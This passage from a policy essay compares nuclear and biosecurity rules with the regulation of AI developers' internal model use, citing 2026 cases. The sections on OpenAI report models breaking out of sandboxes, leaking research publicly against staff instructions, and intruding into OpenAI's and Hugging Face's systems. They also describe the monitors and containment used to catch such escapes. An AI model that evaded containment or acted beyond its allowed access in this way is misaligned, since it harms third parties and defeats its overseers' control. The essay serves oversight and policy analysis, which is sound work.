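These laws go further than American biology policy in requiring private AI developers above the threshold to report on internal use. A privately funded laboratory that enhances an unlisted pathogen may not have to report to the government at all. But a federally funded virologist may need approval before she starts, while the AI developer mainly has to write a plan, follow it and report.

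Amodei wants federal legislation that would add testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, and speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without adequate human control. Such a law would apply to developers directly, so it would not matter who had paid for a model. Private funding may make the law harder to pass, but it is not a legal barrier.

### Mythos Preview under the older rules

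Claude Mythos Preview illustrates the timing of these rules. Anthropic made an early version available for internal use on 24 February 2026, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), which it published on 7 April. The public did not have the model during those six weeks, and even in April Anthropic gave access only to a limited group of partners, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. The partners could use it only for cybersecurity work.

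The table shows when a rule modelled on each regime would first have applied if it had been in force and covered AI models.

| Rule modelled on | What triggers the rule | First application to Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Born-secret nuclear law | Someone produces information that fits the definition | Before 24 February, as soon as the weights existed |
| The July 2026 research policy | Someone proposes risky work, or finds a danger during it | Before training if reviewers foresaw the danger; otherwise when staff found it |
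| The 2011 review of the bird flu papers | An author submits a paper | Shortly before 7 April |
| Screening of DNA orders | A customer orders from a supplier | When Anthropic bought or rented the chips |
| The lock on benchtop synthesisers | A user starts a job | At the start of training, and at each later use |
| The deemed-export rule | A foreign national gets access to controlled technology | By 24 February for foreign staff with access to the weights; never for American staff |
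| Executive Order 14409 | The developer prepares to give partners access | About 8 March, if the government took its full 30 days |

The rule modelled on nuclear law would have applied early, but only if its definition covered the weights. Officials could have written a broad definition that covered every large model, or a narrow one based on hacking ability. They might not have been able to apply the narrow one until someone had tested the model. The check on chip purchases would have come even earlier, perhaps before Anthropic had decided what to train, so it would have revealed almost nothing about this model.

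Research review would have depended on what people could foresee. Anthropic had some warning, because early signs during training suggested that the model would have very strong general abilities. The company was worried enough to spend 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment before allowing widespread internal use, which it had never done before. The review was meant to make sure that the model would not damage the company's own systems.

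This review took a day, and staff began using the model soon after, which makes it the best evidence in this case that a check before internal use is practical. It also shows how much such a check can miss. Ninzaverse's *anthropic built claude mythos and said no one is ready for it* quotes the system card's admission that Anthropic was "not aware of the level of risk" from earlier versions when it first deployed them internally. The newsletter adds that the problems came to light during real use. A longer review might have found some of them. Even if it had not, the duty to stop and report in the 2026 research policy would have been useful.

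A compute threshold might not have settled the matter either, because Anthropic has not disclosed whether it used more than 10²⁶ operations to train Mythos Preview.

Six weeks may also be a short period of internal use. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model, the strongest that Anthropic's staff now use, scores 186.3 on the company's capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. The August model had been in-house for roughly four months when Kaplan wrote. Unless Anthropic was preparing to give partners access, a review timed like the one in Executive Order 14409 would not yet have begun for any of the three.

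## What secrecy rules leave out: models that act and risks that overseers must see

Secrecy and screening rules focus on the people who might obtain a bomb design or a DNA sequence. The sixth premise of the objection to older precedents is that an AI model is different because it can act on its own. A model could do harm from inside its developer even if its weights stay secret and every employee behaves well. OpenAI had several such cases in 2026.

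### Models that left their test environments

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how an unreleased model, built to work alone for long periods, behaved when staff used it under limited, monitored conditions. In one evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff told it to post its results only to the company's internal messaging system, but it followed the contest's instructions to post on a public site. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it off outside networks. Earlier models had given up at the same barrier.

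The post revealed an improved training method. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already built on it. One later entry came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which an outside company was testing on the same contest. OpenAI's model had leaked the company's research to a competitor's model, although no employee had broken a rule. A nuclear-style clearance, which depends on a person's character and loyalty, would not have prevented this.

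OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new tests based on the failures. It also added a monitor that tracks the whole sequence of steps, because each one could look acceptable even when the overall result was not. It then replayed some of the earlier tasks, found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and restored limited access.

The July attack on Hugging Face was more serious. During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls that separated them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and Hugging Face's. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A rule that took effect at release would therefore never have applied to it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement,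 Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, says the attack lasted roughly two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models reached real organisations during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

OpenAI tightened its controls after July, but on 20 September another research model got out. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that it exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. While working on a training task that involved searching, the model sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the work took about two and a half hours.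 OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and closed the gap.

The monitoring worked much better than it had in July, but staff responded slowly by the company's own standard. Under OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from a month earlier, staff should pause the activity behind a top-priority alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If the September alert was top-priority, they took about five times that long. By November OpenAI had a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, and another that pauses work automatically if a model reaches the internet. The automatic pause may be more useful because it takes effect without anyone having to decide to use it.

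These cases confirm the sixth premise, but they count mainly against secrecy rules. Biology has long dealt with a similar problem, since a virus can escape from a laboratory without anyone choosing to release it. Virologists therefore work behind physical barriers, and under the July 2026 research policy they are to stop and report an unexpected danger. The comparison is limited because a virus, unlike an AI model, cannot study a barrier and look for gaps in it. OpenAI now uses teams of its strongest models to look for such gaps first, and it will have to repeat the search whenever it trains a stronger model.

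One nuclear rule, need-to-know, does carry over, because a company can apply it to a model as well as to a person. During research, OpenAI restricts the files, tools and networks that a model can reach. But staff want a model that can do real work, which requires access. Need-to-know similarly hindered work in the Manhattan Project. Once OpenAI clears a model for ordinary staff use, the model can reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI accepts more risk at this stage and relies more on the model's alignment, filters and monitoring.

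### The case for openness

Secrecy also makes oversight harder, because outsiders who oversee an organisation's internal use of AI need to learn what has gone wrong there. An AI law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act could stop an engineer from telling a reporter, an outside scientist or a state official that a model had tried to escape, if the law's definition of secret information were broad enough.

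Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that outsiders can learn about a released product because users complain, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors look for faults. When a model is used only internally, outsiders learn only what the company chooses to disclose. Kwon and Casper add that the public has a stake in internal use even if every released product is safe, since companies use their internal models to decide what to build next and how fast.

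The Hugging Face attack supports their argument. California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the preceding weeks. It also alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. No court has tested these allegations, but OpenAI acknowledged in August that its monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. Hugging Face noticed the attack, but an inspector relying on OpenAI's own alerts in early July might have learned nothing.

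Openness also protects against abuse by the company itself. Stix and colleagues worry that a developer whose models rapidly improve their successors could gather great power before anyone outside noticed, and that this could disrupt democratic institutions. No company has done this, but if one began to, secrecy would make it harder to stop.

Publication can also prompt lawmakers to act. METR's report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research led some people in the field to call for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic kept much of the best evidence out of METR's report to avoid helping rivals, which shows why companies resist full openness.

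### Whether cleared inspectors are enough

Defenders of secrecy can reply that oversight does not require publication. As Kwon and Casper note, American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data, and drug companies must give regulators detailed trial plans and results before and during testing. Stix and colleagues similarly propose that AI developers describe a model's abilities, test results and safeguards to relevant government agencies and their own cleared staff before internal use begins. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), likewise recommends reporting signs of insider threats mainly to regulators in confidence. Publishing them could show a disloyal employee what the company looks for.

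This is a good answer for weights, training methods and unrepaired gaps in a company's defences. It is a weaker answer for whether the oversight works. The public cannot tell whether secret inspectors are competent, whether anyone acts on their warnings, or whether they have come to share the company's outlook. In biology, government auditors could not judge the expertise of reviewers because the health department withheld the reviewers' qualifications. The federal process for reviewing AI models has the same weakness. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many of its details remain confidential. Cleared inspectors also would not reassure anyone who fears that a government and a company might misuse a powerful model together.

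Much of what the public needs to know would reveal little that is sensitive. OpenAI's account of the September escape includes what the agent did, how quickly the monitors detected it and how long the company took to stop it. A legislator could use those facts to judge whether the company's controls are adequate, though a rival could not use them to train a better model. The researchers who tested DNA-screening software similarly published their overall results but restricted access to the dangerous sequences. Deciding what to publish is harder when, as in METR's report, the best evidence of a danger also shows how to reproduce it.

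### Outside assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI is trying a version of confidential inspection without the government. In September, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

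*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out some of the terms. Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. One of the claims it will examine is that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert the company's intentions during internal use. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and may set its own priorities within that run.

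Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

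Critics think this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an unapproved employee approaches an Apollo assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, had been the technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI had overpromised in September and now wanted to abandon the promise quietly. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

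The rules on publication are better than the rules on access. A reader of Apollo's reports should at least be able to tell where evidence is missing. But an employee who has seen something alarming has to reach the assessors through a process that the company controls, and conversations with such employees are the most likely to reveal a problem that nobody thought to look for. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but a voluntary programme is a poor substitute for inspectors with a legal right of entry.

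### What the law requires on internal use

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, both explicitly mention internal use. The EU's duties for makers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and a code of practice spells out how companies that sign it can comply. Kwon and Casper compared the three as they stood in January 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
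|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of internal use | Explicit | Explicit, but limited to New York | Systems a company puts into service for its own use, with an exemption for those built and used solely for scientific research |
| Regular reporting | Confidential summary of internal-use risks each quarter | Confidential summary of internal-use risks each quarter | Mainly a general safety framework; a detailed model report when the model goes on the market |
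| Review of the developer's safety framework or assessment | Once a year, by the developer | Once a year, by the developer | When the model's abilities change materially, as the developer judges it |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Serious incidents at any point in the model's life |
| Register of covered developers | No | Yes | Not part of the comparison |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for covered employees | No | Not part of the comparison |

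Kwon and Casper find three kinds of gap in these rules: unclear scope, checks at fixed points on systems that change continuously, and regulators' dependence on what companies tell them. The scope of both American laws is unclear partly because certain duties apply only when a model is used "extensively" inside the company, and neither law defines that word. A company that gives an unreleased model to thousands of employees presumably uses it extensively, but it is less clear whether a company that gives it to twenty researchers does, even if they let it run thousands of agents at once.

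Quarterly summaries are too infrequent for models that change quickly. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, and a similar period of internal use could begin and end between two summaries. Neither state specifies which changes to a model require a new disclosure before the next summary is due. The IAPS guide suggests a better approach, in which developers would file a new report whenever they start to use a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would have to argue in it that this use is safe. To limit the work, most reports could concentrate on the most capable or riskiest internal model.

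The incident deadlines are too long to help stop an attack like the one in July, which lasted less than 72 hours. Reports filed by those deadlines can still help officials warn other possible victims and learn from what happened. The 2026 biology policy is stricter and requires an immediate stop and a report within 24 hours.

The two studies describe the European rules differently. IAPS holds that all three regimes require reports on the risks of internal use. Kwon and Casper find that the EU requires its detailed model report only when a model goes on the market, so regulators have a more general document until then. On their reading, a model that never leaves the company might never need the detailed report, although the developer would still have to report serious incidents.

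A developer can narrow its duties further by how it interprets them. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the Californian and European rules. The framework covers models OpenAI has released, but covers those it uses internally only "in some cases". For internal models, OpenAI considers risks from models that circumvent oversight. What happened in July fits that description fairly well, but OpenAI was testing the main model involved, and it is debatable whether a test counts as internal deployment.

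Neither American law provides an independent way to verify what a company reports, which is the most serious gap. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI's agents escaped containment more than 80 times, as Katz's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (2026) reports. *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026), from Focal News, a small San Francisco outlet, adds that by the state's count the company disclosed only 28. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing state investigations, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). The figures may not be accepted in court, where the two sides may disagree about what counts as an escape. But if officials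 have to sue a company to establish how many incidents it had, its regular reports are inadequate.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from 2025, would let regulators demand a developer's code, data and weights. Kwon and Casper point out that it could be enforced only against systems that companies release, and that regulators would first have to know which company to ask. In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The proposal would directly cover one of the most consequential internal uses of AI.

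### Who reviews a model before staff use it

The law mostly requires plans and reports, but OpenAI has adopted something closer to biology's review of experiments. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outsiders. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

Before staff can use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests how well it follows the company's intentions and how easily monitors can detect bad behaviour. A model that writes out its plan to cheat while reasoning, for example, is easier to monitor than one that does not. Some tests look for particular failures, such as getting round a security restriction. Others replay records of earlier work with the company's coding tool to see how the new model behaves. Once the model leaves the research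 environment, OpenAI monitors everything the model does, and it generally requires staff who use the coding tool to run an automatic check on risky actions.

The review comes before ordinary staff use, but researchers already use a model in the research stage, sometimes on a very large scale. For example, 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. The July and September escapes also happened in this stage, so the review would have prevented neither. OpenAI relies on containment and monitoring during research. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It admitted that documents as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power are still an aspiration.

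In biology the equivalent review should happen before the experiment, and the people who carry it out differ too.

| | Federally funded biology, 2026 policy | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When review takes place | Before the work begins, then at least yearly | Before a model leaves the research stage, and again before release |
| Who assesses the risk | The researcher and a committee at her institution | OpenAI's staff; its Safety Advisory Group may check the decision |
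| Who decides | The funding agency, after advice from a government-wide body | OpenAI's leadership |
| Who can overrule the institution | The agency, by refusing or withdrawing money | No outside body; a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board has oversight |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from across the company. Under the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends safeguards, which senior management can approve or reject. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that the group reviews reports on a model's abilities and safeguards and judges the remaining risk. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but the November account still gives roles to the group and the board committee.

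Biology's 2017 framework had a similar weakness. The health department's reviewers could only advise the agency that wanted to fund a project, and the agency could ignore them as long as it reported its decision. But the agency had no product to sell, whereas OpenAI's managers have to weigh the group's advice against the months of work that a useful model could save them. OpenAI's framework also gives them considerable discretion, since it requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks, and the company judges what is sufficient.

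OpenAI has nevertheless accepted delays and extra computing costs because of its internal controls. The company paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer, kept its largest planned run on hold, and stopped its most advanced training again in September. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. EconoTimes reports that the company also delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because it could not yet meet its own safety standards. These are real sacrifices in a close race, but most of them followed an attack that had already made the company's failures public, so they are weaker evidence of what its managers would do about a danger that only they knew of.

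Even a strict and independent reviewer would miss some dangers. OpenAI found the worst behaviors of its long-running model only after staff started using it, because earlier tests had missed them. Review before staff use must therefore be combined with continued monitoring and a duty to report the findings.

Under OpenAI's reporting procedure, any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, and if colleagues disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. Its members may therefore have to decide whether to publicise the failure of safeguards they had recommended.
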